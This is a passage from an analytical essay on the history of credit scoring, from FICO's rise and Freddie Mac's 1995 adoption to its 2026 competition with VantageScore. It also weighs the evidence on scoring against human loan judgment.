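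The Act itself contained an exception for age that only lenders with a statistically sound scorecard could use. White House papers on the 1976 bill, held by the Ford Library (1976), describe such a scorecard as a requirement for lenders that wanted to consider age. Poon is right that Congress did not simply endorse scoring, but she goes too far in saying that what boosted it was not written into the regulation.

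Her argument about price is plausible for medium-sized lenders. If a scorecard lets a lender skip 40 percent of its credit bureau reports, as in the earlier calculation, a lender with 40,000 applications would save $20,000, which is $12,000 less than the scorecard cost. The scorecard would break even if it also eliminated a one-in-ten chance of losing $120,000 in a lawsuit. The small-town bank from that calculation would save so little on reports that it would have to fear lawsuits much more to justify buying a scorecard. One trade association predicted that the rules would drive small lenders out of business "in droves".

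There is little direct evidence that the Act led lenders to adopt scoring. Robert Sanderson, the former Fair Isaac employee who described the Household test, told Poon that it forced a number of them to do so because scoring let them demonstrate consistency. He was in a good position to see this, but his account rests on memory rather than sales records. Annual figures for the number of lenders buying scorecards would be more useful, especially if they showed a jump after 1975. Fair Isaac's history dates the change in lenders' attitudes to about 1972, two years before the Act, so the law cannot have started it.

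Mortgage lending suggests that legal pressure alone was not enough to spread scoring. Congress banned racial discrimination in housing finance in 1968, and the Equal Credit Opportunity Act also covered mortgages, but mortgage lenders did not use scoring until the mid-1990s. They made fewer and larger loans than card issuers, so they had less to gain from saving a few dollars on each application. The law probably made the most difference to lenders that handled so many applications for small loans that a scorecard already nearly paid for itself.

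## How one brand of score became the standard, 1970 to 2026

Fair Isaac built its early scorecards for one lender at a time, so the barber's 183 points meant something only at the bank that had bought the table. For lenders everywhere to use the same score, somebody had to hold computer-readable records on borrowers all over the country, and in 1970 nobody did.

### Local files and national bureaus

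Most early credit bureaus were cooperatives that local merchants set up to pool their customers' payment histories. *A Century of Consumer Credit Reporting in America* (Hunt, 2005) describes how a trade association let bureaus exchange files between cities and issued scrip they could use to pay one another. In 1960 the bureaus produced 60 million reports using filing cabinets, the post and the telephone, but the largest bureaus covered a handful of cities at most.

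Bank credit cards made this arrangement inadequate. In 1968 retailers held nearly six times as much revolving credit (debt that customers can run up and pay down as they like) as banks did, but ten years later the two held about the same amount. A bank that offered cards nationally needed files from across the country and wanted to get them by computer. The largest city bureaus automated first, starting with Los Angeles in 1965, but most bureaus could not afford to. As late as 1975, two-thirds of the association's members were in towns of 20,000 people or fewer.

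The big bureaus bought others, and the association's membership fell from about 2,200 in 1965 to about 500 in 2005. Poon counts five major bureaus at the end of the 1970s and three by the end of the 1980s, now called Equifax, Experian and TransUnion. Growth also led to more growth because, as Hunt explains, a lender can be surer of seeing all of an applicant's debts when a bureau covers more lenders, so it has more reason to join that bureau.

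The older bureaus had also clipped newspapers and collected neighbourhood gossip. Early computers had little memory, so according to Marketplace the bureaus kept facts such as how many credit cards someone had and dropped vaguer remarks, such as how responsible the person seemed. On this account, the bureaus chose what to keep because storage was limited, not because they had tested which facts predicted repayment. Nobody could later use these files to check whether the dropped remarks had been useful.

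### The bureau score

The bureaus disliked Fair Isaac, which had told lenders that scorecards would save them money on bureau reports. That changed after a contact at a Kansas bank suggested, in the late 1970s, building scorecards from bureau data alone. The resulting product, PreScore, let banks score people who had never applied to them. Banks were already mailing millions of card offers, but their rules for choosing recipients excluded anyone with a single failing. PreScore replaced those rules with points and gave lenders a new reason to buy bureau data.

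Fair Isaac first built PreScore separately for each bank, then made a general version for each bureau from sample files on magnetic tape. Its founders had believed that a scorecard worked only for the population it was built from. Giving up that principle let Fair Isaac sell to lenders that were too new to have enough records of their own or too small to afford a custom scorecard. It also spared Fair Isaac the work of photographing and coding old files.

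Fair Isaac then began selling the score itself, releasing its first general bureau score in 1989. By 1991 it had a version at each of the three bureaus. A bureau score uses only a bureau's files, so it leaves out income and occupation, which the bureaus found too costly to collect reliably.

Fair Isaac was not the first company to sell scores through the bureaus. Poon attributes its success partly to its existing customers, who included nearly every important lender in the country. Its sales staff persuaded the largest of these lenders to ask the bureaus for a Fair Isaac score. When TRW, the forerunner of Experian, tried to back out of contract talks at the last minute, lenders threatened to take their business to another bureau.

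The three bureaus held different data, so each needed its own formula, but Fair Isaac adjusted the results so that a given score stood for the same odds at all three. A lender with a cutoff of 660 could move from Equifax to TransUnion and keep the cutoff, but it would have to set a new one if it switched to another company's score. Fair Isaac's annual sales grew from about $50 million in 1991 to over $250 million in 1999, and Poon attributes the growth largely to these bureau scores.

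Lenders could check FICO's accuracy against their own past accounts. But a common scale and good contacts would have helped any score that predicted reasonably well, even if another predicted better.

### Freddie Mac's decision in 1995

Mortgage lenders needed more persuading. Sally Taylor, the FICO vice president, told Marketplace that as a product manager she had explained scoring to mortgage brokers over many lunches. The decisive customers were Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two companies the federal government had created to keep money flowing into housing. They buy mortgages from lenders, who can then lend the money again. They pool these mortgages and sell investors securities that pay out of the borrowers' monthly payments. Because they guarantee the payments, they bear the loss when borrowers default, so they set rules for the loans they will buy.

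Those rules once filled thick books. *From New Deal institutions to capital markets* (Poon, 2009) describes how lenders interpreted them differently, so that one lender's "A-" loan might look like another's "B". Brokers, who earned commission on each loan, also assembled the applicant's credit report from several bureaus, which gave them a chance to make it look better. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac responded with more rules, but according to one former Fair Isaac specialist, anyone who followed these exactly would never have made a loan.

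In a letter dated 11 July 1995, Freddie Mac endorsed bureau scores and treated a FICO score of 660 as a rough minimum for a "prime" loan. Fannie Mae adopted the same threshold in October. Both also supplied lenders with automated underwriting software, which assesses a mortgage application from the borrower's finances, the value of the house and the credit score, which brokers could not alter because the bureau calculated it.

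Freddie Mac had evidence that the scores worked, so its adoption of them does not fit the claim that scoring spread without proof. In its studies, borrowers with scores below 620 were 18 times as likely to enter foreclosure as those with scores above 660. But Freddie Mac did not look for the combination of credit bureau data that best predicted mortgage default. It used a ready-made score designed for credit cards and small loans. Fair Isaac had hoped to design a special score for mortgages and never learned why Freddie Mac preferred the general one.

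Fannie Mae may have had little choice. Industry insiders told Poon that Fannie Mae was receiving loans that Freddie Mac had rejected. Suppose that 100 loans meet both companies' written rules, that ten of them have low scores, and that each company buys half of each kind. If Freddie Mac starts rejecting the low-scoring loans, all ten go to Fannie Mae, and their share of its purchases rises from 10 percent to 18 percent. A buyer in that position has to adopt the score or something equally good at spotting the loans its competitor refuses.

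### A number for investors

An investor who buys part of a pool of thousands of mortgages never sees the borrowers or their files. Before 1995, these investors relied on descriptions of the whole pool, such as its average interest rate and how widely the houses were spread across the country. Bureau scores also let them compare individual borrowers, using the same number the lender had used.

Standard & Poor's, an agency that rates the safety of debts, spread the use of FICO scores beyond Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. It offered to test other companies' underwriting software and used FICO scores in the tests, which gave software makers a reason to include the scores. In 1998 about half of prime mortgages and 30 percent of others had a credit score in their data files, and by 2003 nearly all did.

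After the secrecy of the FICO formula became a political issue, Fannie Mae removed the score from its own underwriting model but still required lenders to submit it. Poon infers that investors needed the score to compare Fannie Mae's securities with others. If so, the score was by then useful to Fannie Mae only as a measure investors recognized.

Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac mostly used the scale to separate good loans from bad ones. Other lenders used it to set prices, offering "subprime" loans at higher interest rates to people with scores below 660. One of these lenders, First Franklin, had the slogan "Score it, price it, close it". Private companies issued $37 billion of securities backed by subprime loans in the first quarter of 2003 and $114 billion in the first quarter of 2006. Then house prices fell, interest rates rose and defaults climbed sharply. The losses grew into a worldwide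 financial crisis.

Poon argues that the shared score made this market possible. The timing fits, since scores became almost universal in mortgage data just before the boom. But other things also encouraged investors, including rising house prices and the top ratings that agencies gave many of the securities. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac held about $170 billion of private subprime securities when the crisis began.

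The crisis also does not show that the scores ranked borrowers wrongly. People with higher scores can remain the better risks even when defaults double at every score, as in the OCC's example of a scorecard whose odds had halved. A lender that had set its interest rates by the old odds could then lose money on borrowers at every score. A bureau score does not include house prices or loan terms, so lenders could not have learned from it that the odds were about to change.

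After the government took control of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac in September 2008, the two companies continued to require FICO scores. The upfront fees they charge on a mortgage now depend partly on the borrower's score.

Meanwhile, bureau data had spread to other uses. Insurers once paid Retail Credit to ask neighbours about a driver's habits, and many now use scores based on credit files. Hunt cites testimony from 2003 that such scores were effective in car insurance. Insurers need to predict claims, so evidence that a score predicts missed loan payments is not enough to show that it works for insurance. Hunt also lists specialised bureaus that serve landlords, phone companies and banks opening new accounts, and notes that credit files can affect whether someone gets a job.

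These users do not all need the same score. An insurer that keeps its own risks can use any formula, and so can a large card issuer. A Citibank analyst told Poon that a bank of Citibank's size could probably build its own tools. But a mortgage lender that plans to sell its loans has to use a score that the buyers accept.

### How a standard locks in

*Path Dependence*, an encyclopedia article on economic history, uses railways to explain why buyers may prefer a popular standard. A track gauge is more valuable to a railway if more of its connecting lines use that gauge. The economist W. Brian Arthur presented the best-known model of this process in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, a 1983 working paper that he revised and published in 1989.

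In a simple version of the model, half of all lenders are suited to score A and half to score B. A lender gets a value of 10 from the score that suits it and 6 from the other, plus 1 for every lender already using the score it picks. Lenders arrive one at a time, in random order, and never switch. At first, each picks the score that suits it. Once A is five users ahead, even a lender suited to B does better with A, because the extra users add 5 and the better fit adds only 4. Every later lender then picks A. On average, one score gains a five-user lead after 25 lenders have arrived, and which score wins depends entirely on the order in which they arrive.

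A worse score can remain the standard in the same way after a better one appears. Suppose 100 lenders use an old score that saves each of them $50 a loan by reducing defaults. A new score would save them $60. Either score is worth another $1 a loan to a lender for every other lender that uses the same score, because investors pay more for loans they can easily compare.

| A lender's situation | Value of the score itself | Value from other users | Total per loan |
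| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Everyone keeps the old score | $50 | $99 | $149 |
| It switches alone | $60 | $0 | $60 |
| Everyone switches | $60 | $99 | $159 |

No lender will switch alone, although all of them would be $10 a loan better off if they switched together. If 45 lenders agreed to switch first, the next one would gain $1 by joining them, and the others would follow. A large buyer of loans can have the same effect by announcing that it will pay as much for loans with the new score as for loans with the old one.

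### Whether a better score was kept out

The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis object that people often assert this kind of inefficient lock-in but seldom demonstrate it. In their best-known example, the QWERTY keyboard, they found that the evidence for the rival Dvorak layout was weak and that some of it came from August Dvorak himself. They also point out that an old standard is inefficient only if switching would cost less than it gained. If new software and training cost $15 a loan in the example above, lenders would be right to keep the old score. If the new score is better, its owner can expect to profit from it later, and so has a reason to pay early users to switch.

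There is little evidence that FICO kept out a better score in 1995. Freddie Mac did not look for the best way to use bureau data, so it may have missed a better one, but nobody has identified it. Any loss may also have been small, because Freddie Mac's software combined the score with facts about the loan and the house.

The evidence is better for later years. In October 2022 the Federal Housing Finance Agency (FHFA), which regulates Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, approved two newer scores, Fair Isaac's FICO 10T and VantageScore 4.0, which comes from a company the three bureaus created in 2006 to compete with FICO. FHFA (2022) said that Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac had required the existing version, Classic FICO, for nearly 20 years. FHFA's *Credit Scores*, a policy page updated in October 2026, describes the newer scores as better at predicting default. Yet Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac accepted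 neither until April 2026.

For three and a half years, FHFA kept in place a score that it considered less accurate than two approved alternatives. One came from Fair Isaac, so Fair Isaac's market power cannot fully explain the delay. Lenders and investors had also built their systems around one version of FICO. FHFA's consultation drew nearly a thousand survey responses, many about the timetable and the need for data. In January 2025, the agency postponed the change indefinitely after complaints from the industry.

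This looks like lock-in, but it does not fully answer Liebowitz and Margolis's objection. FHFA does not say how much more accurate the new scores are, or compare the benefit with the cost of switching. Outsiders can now study the difference in accuracy, because Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac have published the new scores for tens of millions of old loans. But a simple comparison on those loans could unfairly favor the new scores, because lenders had already used Classic FICO to turn away many low scorers, a problem known as selective labels.

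### FICO and VantageScore in 2026

VantageScore turned Fair Isaac's partners into competitors. Fair Isaac sued the bureaus in 2006, alleging among other things that the venture broke antitrust law. Equifax settled, and a federal appeals court ruled for the other defendants in 2011. Later antitrust complaints were about Fair Isaac's own power. The Justice Department investigated the company in 2020 but closed the case the same year. Buyers of scores also sued Fair Isaac that year, and in 2023 a federal judge in Chicago let part of their case continue. *some thoughts on FICO* (scuttleblurb, 2026), from an investors' newsletter, says Fair Isaac shrugged off an antitrust investigation while raising prices "at a blistering pace".

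FHFA director Bill Pulte says the price of a FICO score has risen 1,800 percent since 2020. Bolivar (2026), in *Pulte targets FICO ‘monopolies’ while lenders shift to VantageScore*, reports that lenders and brokers in Fair Isaac's Preferred Program now pay $10 wholesale, which covers both Classic FICO and FICO 10T. If Pulte was comparing with that price, a score cost about 53 cents in 2020. Ehsan (2026), in *FICO Just Stopped Giving Guidance as It Rewrites Mortgage Pricing*, reports that the rival VantageScore costs 99 cents.

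A rise like that is easier to sustain when customers cannot go elsewhere. The sums are small for a home buyer, though. In American Banker's *Fannie, Freddie add VantageScore, keep tri-merge*, a trade association's president said that credit information made up less than 1 percent of closing costs. In October 2025 Fair Isaac began to license scores directly to the firms that compile credit reports for mortgage lenders, so those firms could avoid buying the scores through the bureaus.

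FHFA began to open the market in July 2025, when it announced that lenders could choose between Classic FICO and VantageScore 4.0. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac accepted the first VantageScore loans from a limited group of lenders in April 2026. The Federal Housing Administration, which insures mortgages, said the same day that it would permit both newer scores, according to FHFA's *Homebuying Advances into New Era of Credit Score Competition* (2026). On 4 September Pulte ordered Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac to accept VantageScore from every lender. Fair Isaac's shares fell about 20 percent that day, as Once (2026), in *FHFA opens VantageScore 4.0 to all GSE lenders immediately*, reports. The position at Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac is now as follows:

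| Score | Owner | Can lenders use it? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Classic FICO | Fair Isaac | Yes; FHFA expects to retire it but has set no date |
| VantageScore 4.0 | The three bureaus | Yes; open to all approved lenders since September 2026 |
| FICO 10T | Fair Isaac | Not yet, although FHFA approved it in 2022 |

Lenders have adopted VantageScore quickly. Between May and August 2026, they used it for more than 9 percent of the mortgages that Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac turned into securities, even though only 50 lenders could take part. In September, 37 percent of the conventional applications created in Fannie Mae's underwriting software included a VantageScore. Many lenders obtain both a VantageScore and a FICO score, so the VantageScore did not necessarily determine the outcome of all those applications. Pennymac, for instance, requires both scores on VantageScore loans that it buys from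 other lenders.

The three largest mortgage lenders now offer VantageScore, according to *Pennymac adopts VantageScore as bi-merge debate heats up* (Finkelstein, 2026). Rocket Mortgage plans to make it the preferred score for eligible loans made directly to borrowers. But a 44-year veteran of the industry cited in *Lenders skeptical as VantageScore shifts mortgage credit rules* (Once, 2026) expects it to take a long time to become standard.

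The speed of the change supports part of Liebowitz and Margolis's argument. The bureaus, which own VantageScore, had the motive and the means to offer a low price because they also sell the credit reports that every score is based on. The change also supports Arthur's model, because VantageScore had been on sale for twenty years but was little used in this market until the two main buyers of mortgages accepted it. The new competition is limited. On the day he opened the market to VantageScore, Pulte called the bureaus "cartel-like" over the price of credit reports (Sinnock 2026, *Pulte*). Their trade group replied that they operate legally.

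Having two scores creates a new problem for investors because the same number from two companies may not mean the same odds of repayment. United Wholesale Mortgage, a large lender, has seen borrowers with a FICO score of 642 get a VantageScore of 708. Lenders used to subtract 20 points from a VantageScore before working out a loan's fee. They stopped on 1 October, so the fee for such a borrower is now based on 708 if the lender picks VantageScore and 642 if it picks FICO.

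FHFA lets lenders choose the score separately for each loan, so they can use whichever is higher. Suppose borrowers who should score 680 have two scores, each independently as likely to be 20 points too high as 20 points too low. If lenders use only one score, the average is 680. If they always submit the higher of the two, they submit 700 three-quarters of the time and 660 the rest, for an average of 690. The average rises 10 points even though the loans are just as risky. FHFA says it will develop safeguards "as appropriate".

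## Tests of scoring against human judgment, 1954 to the present

In 1954, shortly before Fair Isaac sold its first scorecard, the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about twenty studies that compared experts' predictions about people with those of a formula. In all but one, the formula did at least as well as the experts, and a critic later found a statistical error in the exception. Meehl was writing about psychologists and psychiatrists, but loan officers also try to predict what a person will do from several facts about them.

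### Experts and formulas outside lending

In one of the studies, from 1943, counsellors predicted new college students' grades. They had each student's aptitude score and school record, tests of interests and personality, an eight-page questionnaire and an interview. A formula that used only the aptitude score and the school record predicted women's grades about as well as the counsellors did, and men's grades better, according to Grove and Meehl (1996), in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*.

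In a 1941 study, psychiatrists predicted how 343 patients with schizophrenia would respond to electroshock therapy. They were right about 45 percent of the time, while a 30-item scale with weights its author had set by hand was right about 81 percent of the time. But many of the scale's items were impressions from psychiatric examinations, so the psychiatrists had noticed useful things about their patients but were bad at combining them.

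Formulas can predict better than people partly because people are inconsistent. The psychologist Lewis Goldberg took 29 clinicians' judgments of personality test results and fitted a formula to each clinician's ratings to imitate how that clinician weighed the evidence. Each formula predicted the patients' actual diagnoses slightly better than the clinician it imitated, because it applied the same weights every time. Fifteen later studies of other tasks found the same effect. A scorecard that only imitated a good loan officer might therefore predict repayment better than the loan officer.

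By 1996 Grove had collected 136 studies, on subjects from parole violations to football games. He counted a clear win if one method beat the other by roughly the difference between 50 and 60 percent correct. Formulas won 64 studies, experts won 8, and the other 64 were about even, although the experts had more information in most of the studies. In the full analysis, *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (2000), Grove, Zald and colleagues put the average advantage of formulas at about 10 percent.

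Rona-Tas points out in *Credit assessment as formalized vaticination* that only five of the 136 studies concerned economics. The formula did better in four of the five, but by more than a small margin in only two. The general research therefore gave lenders good reason to expect scoring to work, but it did not show how much scoring would improve their own decisions.

Most psychologists and psychiatrists kept using their own judgment anyway. Grove and Meehl mainly blame poor scientific training, but also clinicians' fear of losing work and their attachment to seeing themselves as experts. Credit managers had some of the same motives, but they had less freedom than clinicians, who often choose how to make a diagnosis. A finance company's head office could overrule its managers by sending every branch a scorecard.

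Lenders also had an outcome they could count. Universities never took formulas as far as banks did. In an interview quoted by Rona-Tas, a former seller of credit scores said that an attempt to sell prediction to universities failed because they "could not come up with a performance definition". Rona-Tas puts more weight on the closer and more complicated relationship between teachers and students. In either case, good evidence for formulas in general was not enough to make a profession adopt them.

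### The missing comparison with loan officers

By the end of the 1970s, 60 percent of the largest American banks and 70 percent of finance companies scored at least one type of loan, according to Fishelson-Holstine (2004), in *The Role of Credit Scoring in Increasing Homeownership for Underserved Populations*. Yet in 1979 Chandler and Coffman wrote that nobody had reported a study of whether scoring or human judgment predicted creditworthiness better, though their article is often cited for the claim that scoring is more accurate. They said such a study would need "two parallel systems under well-controlled experimental conditions". Rona-Tas, who quotes them, says lenders settled the question "with surprisingly little direct evidence".

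Most of the evidence came from Fair Isaac, which sold scoring systems. Fishelson-Holstine, a vice president there, writes that its first projects reduced delinquencies (late payments) by as much as 20 to 30 percent without reducing the number of loans. She gives the same range for a typical lender that switches from judgment to scoring. These claims may be true, but she describes no sample or test behind them, and Fair Isaac had a commercial reason to report its successes.

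A few early studies found that borrowers whom loan officers accepted by overriding the scorecard tended to do badly, but the studies compared them with the wrong people. Suppose 16 percent of borrowers accepted by override default, compared with 15 percent of borrowers just above the cutoff and 5 percent of all borrowers. The officers would have found people below the cutoff who were almost as safe as the riskiest ones the scorecard accepted, but a comparison with all borrowers would make the officers' choices look bad. Rona-Tas adds that the studies ignored overrides in the other direction, where an officer refused someone with a passing score.

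The marketing professor Noel Capon published the best-known early critique of scoring in 1982. He objected that scorecards relied on correlation alone, with no theory of why a particular fact should affect repayment, so applicants could lose points for things with no visible connection to how they handled money. This is mainly an objection to how scorecards treat people, since the studies Meehl reviewed suggest that a formula can predict well without explaining anything. But it also has some bearing on accuracy, because nobody can tell when a correlation they do not understand is about to stop holding.

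### Why the share of correct decisions is misleading

Scoring models typically classify 60 to 80 percent of borrowers correctly, which Rona-Tas calls "far from stellar". The figure is hard to interpret because it depends on what share of the borrowers repaid and where the lender sets the cutoff.

His own test shows the problem. He used British records on 902 good borrowers and 323 bad ones and applied several statistical methods to the same eleven facts about them. The table adds a lender that accepts everybody, and works out each lender's result if a good loan earns $100 and a bad one loses $1,000:

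| Method | Correct decisions | Bad borrowers accepted | Good borrowers refused | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accept everybody | 73.6% | 323 | 0 | −$232,800 |
| Linear regression | 74.4% | 299 | 14 | −$210,200 |
| Discriminant analysis | 63.3% | 135 | 314 | −$76,200 |

Linear regression has the highest share of correct decisions but identifies only 24 of the 323 bad borrowers. Discriminant analysis makes more mistakes but loses far less money. All three lenders lose money because they accept people whose odds of repaying are well below the 10 to 1 that a lender needs at these prices.

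With only two outcomes, linear regression and discriminant analysis give weights in the same proportions, so they rank borrowers in the same order. The difference in the table must come from their different cutoffs. Rona-Tas concludes that the choice of method matters in ways nobody understands, but the cutoffs are a simpler explanation, at least here.

The Federal Reserve Board describes a measure that avoids this problem, the Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic. It is the largest gap, at any possible cutoff, between the percentage of bad accounts below the cutoff and the percentage of good accounts below it. It runs from 0 to 100, much like the index David Durand used for single facts in 1941. Discriminant analysis refused 58 percent of the bad British borrowers and 35 percent of the good ones, a gap of 23. Durand got about the same figure from one fact, how long a New England bank's customers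 had been in their occupation. So Rona-Tas was right that the British model was weak, but the share of correct decisions was not a good reason to think so.

He also asks whether default is the right thing to predict. Lenders want profit, and a scorecard that predicts default accurately can still be an imperfect guide to it. About two in five American cardholders pay their whole balance every month, which makes them poor customers even though they are excellent risks. Someone who defaults near the end of a loan may already have paid enough interest to make it profitable. In his view, most banks could not calculate the profit on each account, and both bankers and the public thought that people who paid their debts deserved credit.

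### Freddie Mac's test on old loans

The most direct comparison comes from Freddie Mac, a mortgage buyer with a strong interest in the result. It introduced its automated underwriting software, Loan Prospector, in 1995. After a senator asked for written assurances about the effect on borrowers, it promised in 1996 that the software would be more accurate than human underwriters. Its staff published a test of that promise five years later. *Automated Underwriting* (Gates, Waldron and Zorn, 2003) reports the results with additional data.

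The test used nearly 1,000 mortgages that one large lender had made in 1993 and 1994 under an affordable housing initiative. Human underwriters had judged each loan as either "accept" or "caution". The researchers ran the same loans through a reconstruction of the 1995 software and checked which borrowers had fallen 90 days behind by the middle of 2001:

| Loan Prospector | Human underwriters | Share of loans | Delinquency (average = 1) |
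| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accept | Accept | 24.0% | 0.21 |
| Accept | Caution | 20.8% | 0.21 |
| Caution | Accept | 27.5% | 1.75 |
| Caution | Caution | 27.7% | 1.52 |

When the underwriters and the software disagreed, the software was usually right. With the rows combined, the loans the underwriters accepted became delinquent at 1.03 times the average rate and the loans they doubted at 0.96 times, so their ratings did not help identify the riskier loans. The corresponding rates for the software were 0.21 and 1.63 times the average.

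The 2000 version of the software would have accepted 87 percent of the loans, compared with the underwriters' 52 percent, and the loans it accepted had a delinquency rate about 30 percent below average. However, that version may have been trained on loans made in the same years, which would have made the test easier.

The sample is small. A note on the statistics implies that about 10 percent of all the loans became delinquent. If so, only four or five of the roughly 200 loans that the software accepted and the underwriters doubted went bad, compared with about fifty of the roughly 270 that the underwriters accepted and the software doubted. The gap is too wide to be luck, but the exact ratio could easily have been different. The loans also came from one lender's special programme, whose underwriters may have applied unusual rules. Loan Prospector used more than the credit score, so its success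 was not due to the score alone.

In *The Impact of Credit Scoring on Consumer Lending* (2013), Liran Einav, Mark Jenkins and Jonathan Levin estimated that adopting automated scoring raised profit by about $1,000 a loan at a large American car finance company. Roughly half of the gain came from screening out risky borrowers and half from offering safer ones more generous loans. Profits also became more alike across dealerships, as one would expect if scoring helped most where local staff had poor information. The estimate depends on separating the effect of scoring from other changes at the company, and other lenders might have gained less.

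Neither study could measure the effects of a whole industry changing its method. *Technological Innovation in Mortgage Underwriting and the Growth in Credit* (Foote, Loewenstein and Willen, 2018) describes how statistical models largely replaced human assessment of mortgage risk during the 1990s. In these models, the ratio of a borrower's debt payments to income added little to the prediction of default, although human underwriters had treated it as important. *Financial Technology and the 1990s Housing Boom* (Johnson and Tzur-Ilan, 2024) found that lenders who adopted Loan Prospector increased their share of loans that were large relative to income by around 30 percent, and that house prices rose early in the places where they lent.

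A limit on debt relative to income may have been a poor predictor of which borrowers would default and still have restrained house prices when every lender applied it. Rising prices make default less likely, because an owner who can't keep up the payments can sell. A model that relaxes an old rule may therefore look accurate for years, partly because so many lenders have relaxed the same rule and pushed prices up.

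### Indian banks and the fifteen-cent check

Lenders can also be slow to use a score that works. India's credit bureaus gained a firm legal basis in 2007, and banks could check a customer's score for 15 to 30 cents, less than 0.04 percent of the average loan. *The Relationship Dilemma* (Mishra, Prabhala and Rajan, 2019) examined how often banks checked, using a random 1 percent sample of people in the oldest bureau's files. The study excluded loans secured by gold and loans made to meet government targets, leaving 744,868 loans by state-owned banks and by private banks founded after 1991.

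The state banks and the new private banks both checked almost every new customer from the start. The state banks usually didn't check people who had borrowed from them before. In 2015 they checked before only 23 percent of their loans to existing customers, compared with 72 percent at the new private banks.

The state banks' loans went bad more often when the bank had not checked the borrower with the bureau. Among borrowers with a score, 1.29 percent of unchecked loans were at least 90 days late within a year, compared with 0.51 percent of checked loans. The score was not the only reason, because the gap also appeared among borrowers without one, where 1.95 percent of unchecked loans went bad, compared with 0.78 percent of checked loans. Loan officers who made an inquiry were probably more careful in other ways too.

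Mishra and colleagues estimate that the delinquency rate on the state banks' unchecked loans to existing customers would have fallen from 1.29 to 0.97 percent if those banks had screened applicants as the new private banks did. It would have fallen to 0.57 percent if the loans had also performed as well as similar loans at the private banks. This calculation can only remove loans from the state banks' books, and a bank can usually reduce its delinquency rate by lending less. The lower rate therefore does not by itself show that the state banks would have earned more.

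The study also found mixed evidence on human judgment. Among borrowers whose scores the bank had checked, the bad-loan rate at the new private banks was lower for existing customers (0.45 percent) than for new ones (0.93 percent). Staff there seem to have learned something useful from dealing with customers. At the state banks, the rate was higher for existing customers (0.58 percent) than for new ones (0.44 percent). Mishra and colleagues suggest that loan officers at the state banks used their discretion to be lenient with people they knew.

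State ownership alone does not seem to explain why the state banks checked existing customers so rarely, although a state bank can survive bad decisions that would ruin a private one. India's older private banks, which were too small for the government to nationalise, made inquiries on only 14 percent of applications from existing customers over the whole period, compared with 20 percent at the state banks. Both groups were old and seem to have had a long-standing habit of leaving decisions to officers in rural branches.

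Eight years of competition from banks that checked scores did not force the others to catch up, though all the banks were checking more by the end. Competition was limited, because India's central bank seldom grants new licences and rarely lets a bank close a branch in an underserved area, and state banks still held about 71 percent of outstanding credit. Market selection would presumably work faster where new lenders could enter freely. Even so, the Indian case is a reason not to judge a method by how fast it spreads.

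### Borrowers with thin files

A score that works well on average may work badly for some groups. Blattner and Nelson (2021) found that widely used American credit scores predict default less reliably for groups that lenders have historically underserved. The main cause was thin credit files, which contain too little history to support a good prediction. Fitting the model differently or adding race as an input would not have solved most of the problem.

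Noise can keep people from getting loans even when nobody underestimates their group. Suppose two groups of 100 applicants each contain 50 safe people, with a 4 percent default rate, and 50 risky people, with a 20 percent default rate. At the usual $100 profit per repaid loan and $1,000 loss per default, a lender breaks even at a default rate of about 9 percent. If the first group has full files, the lender can accept its 50 safe members and earn $2,800. If the second group's files are too thin to tell the safe from the risky, every member appears to have a 12 percent risk of default. That estimate is correct on average, but the lender will refuse all 100.

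Blattner and Nelson estimate that making scores equally precise for everyone would close about half of the gap in mortgage approvals. Doing so would require more information about people with thin files. According to industry estimates in the Federal Reserve Board's 2007 report, 35 million to 50 million Americans had no credit file or only a thin one.

Freddie Mac's figures fit this pattern, although its staff used them to argue that the software worked for everyone. They divided each group of borrowers into tenths by predicted risk. Among low- and moderate-income households, the riskiest tenth became delinquent about 110 times as often as the safest. Among other households the ratio was about 500. The software separated borrowers well in both groups, but apparently less sharply in the poorer one. (Very few loans in the safest tenths went bad, so these ratios are rough.)

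Unequal accuracy also affects how to read research on discrimination. *How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?* (Bhutta, Hizmo and Ringo, 2024) found that recorded risk factors such as credit scores and debt explain most of the racial gap in mortgage refusals. This is good evidence that lenders mostly treat applicants with similar records alike, but it does not show whether a low score predicts risk equally well for every group. A lender that follows its rules perfectly may still refuse a reliable person who has little credit history.

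Human judgment could in principle fill gaps in credit records, since a loan officer can ask about rent or a steady job that no bureau has recorded. A person may also notice that a debt in the file belongs to somebody else, which the Federal Reserve Board lists as an advantage of judgment. But the Indian results for borrowers with no score were mixed. When banks checked with the bureau before lending to existing customers without scores, the delinquency rate was 0.64 percent at the new private banks and 1.03 percent at the state banks. Knowing a customer can make up for a missing score only if the officer uses that knowledge to assess risk.

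### Unproven, inaccurate or worse than judgment

There is good evidence that credit scoring was unproven when lenders bought it, but only in a limited sense. There is no good evidence that it was inaccurate or worse than the alternatives, though people who say that scoring won without proof may mean any of the three. Lenders in the 1960s and 1970s had no published comparison of scoring with loan officers, but they could test a scorecard on their own old accounts, as a bank in Dallas did. From the late 1970s, federal rules required validation for scorecards that gave points for age. Freddie Mac knew in 1995 that low scores were associated with foreclosures, but it didn't publish its comparison of scoring with underwriters until later.

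Scores have separated good borrowers from bad ones in large American and Indian samples, although less well for people with little credit history, so the claim that scoring was inaccurate is mostly wrong. Freddie Mac's test, the car lender's profits and research on experts in other fields suggest that scoring was better than the judgment it replaced, and none of the lending evidence shows that it was worse. None of these studies compared scoring with a careful investigation, or with a few simple rules applied consistently. Many investigators falsified their reports, so careful investigations may not have been available at a price lenders would pay.

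Selective labels could also have made human judges look worse than they were. Suppose 1,000 people apply for loans and the staff turn away 200, of whom 80 would have defaulted. The staff rate the other 800 loans "accept" or "caution", but these ratings do not predict who defaults. A researcher with records of only the 800 loans will conclude that the staff have no skill, even though they kept out a group with a 40 percent default rate. Freddie Mac's test avoided part of this problem because the lender had made the loans that underwriters marked "caution", but it still left out the applicants the lender had refused.

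Lending to everyone for a while would not fully solve the problem either. Rona-Tas points out that if people learn a lender has stopped screening, different people will apply, and their results may not hold for its usual customers.

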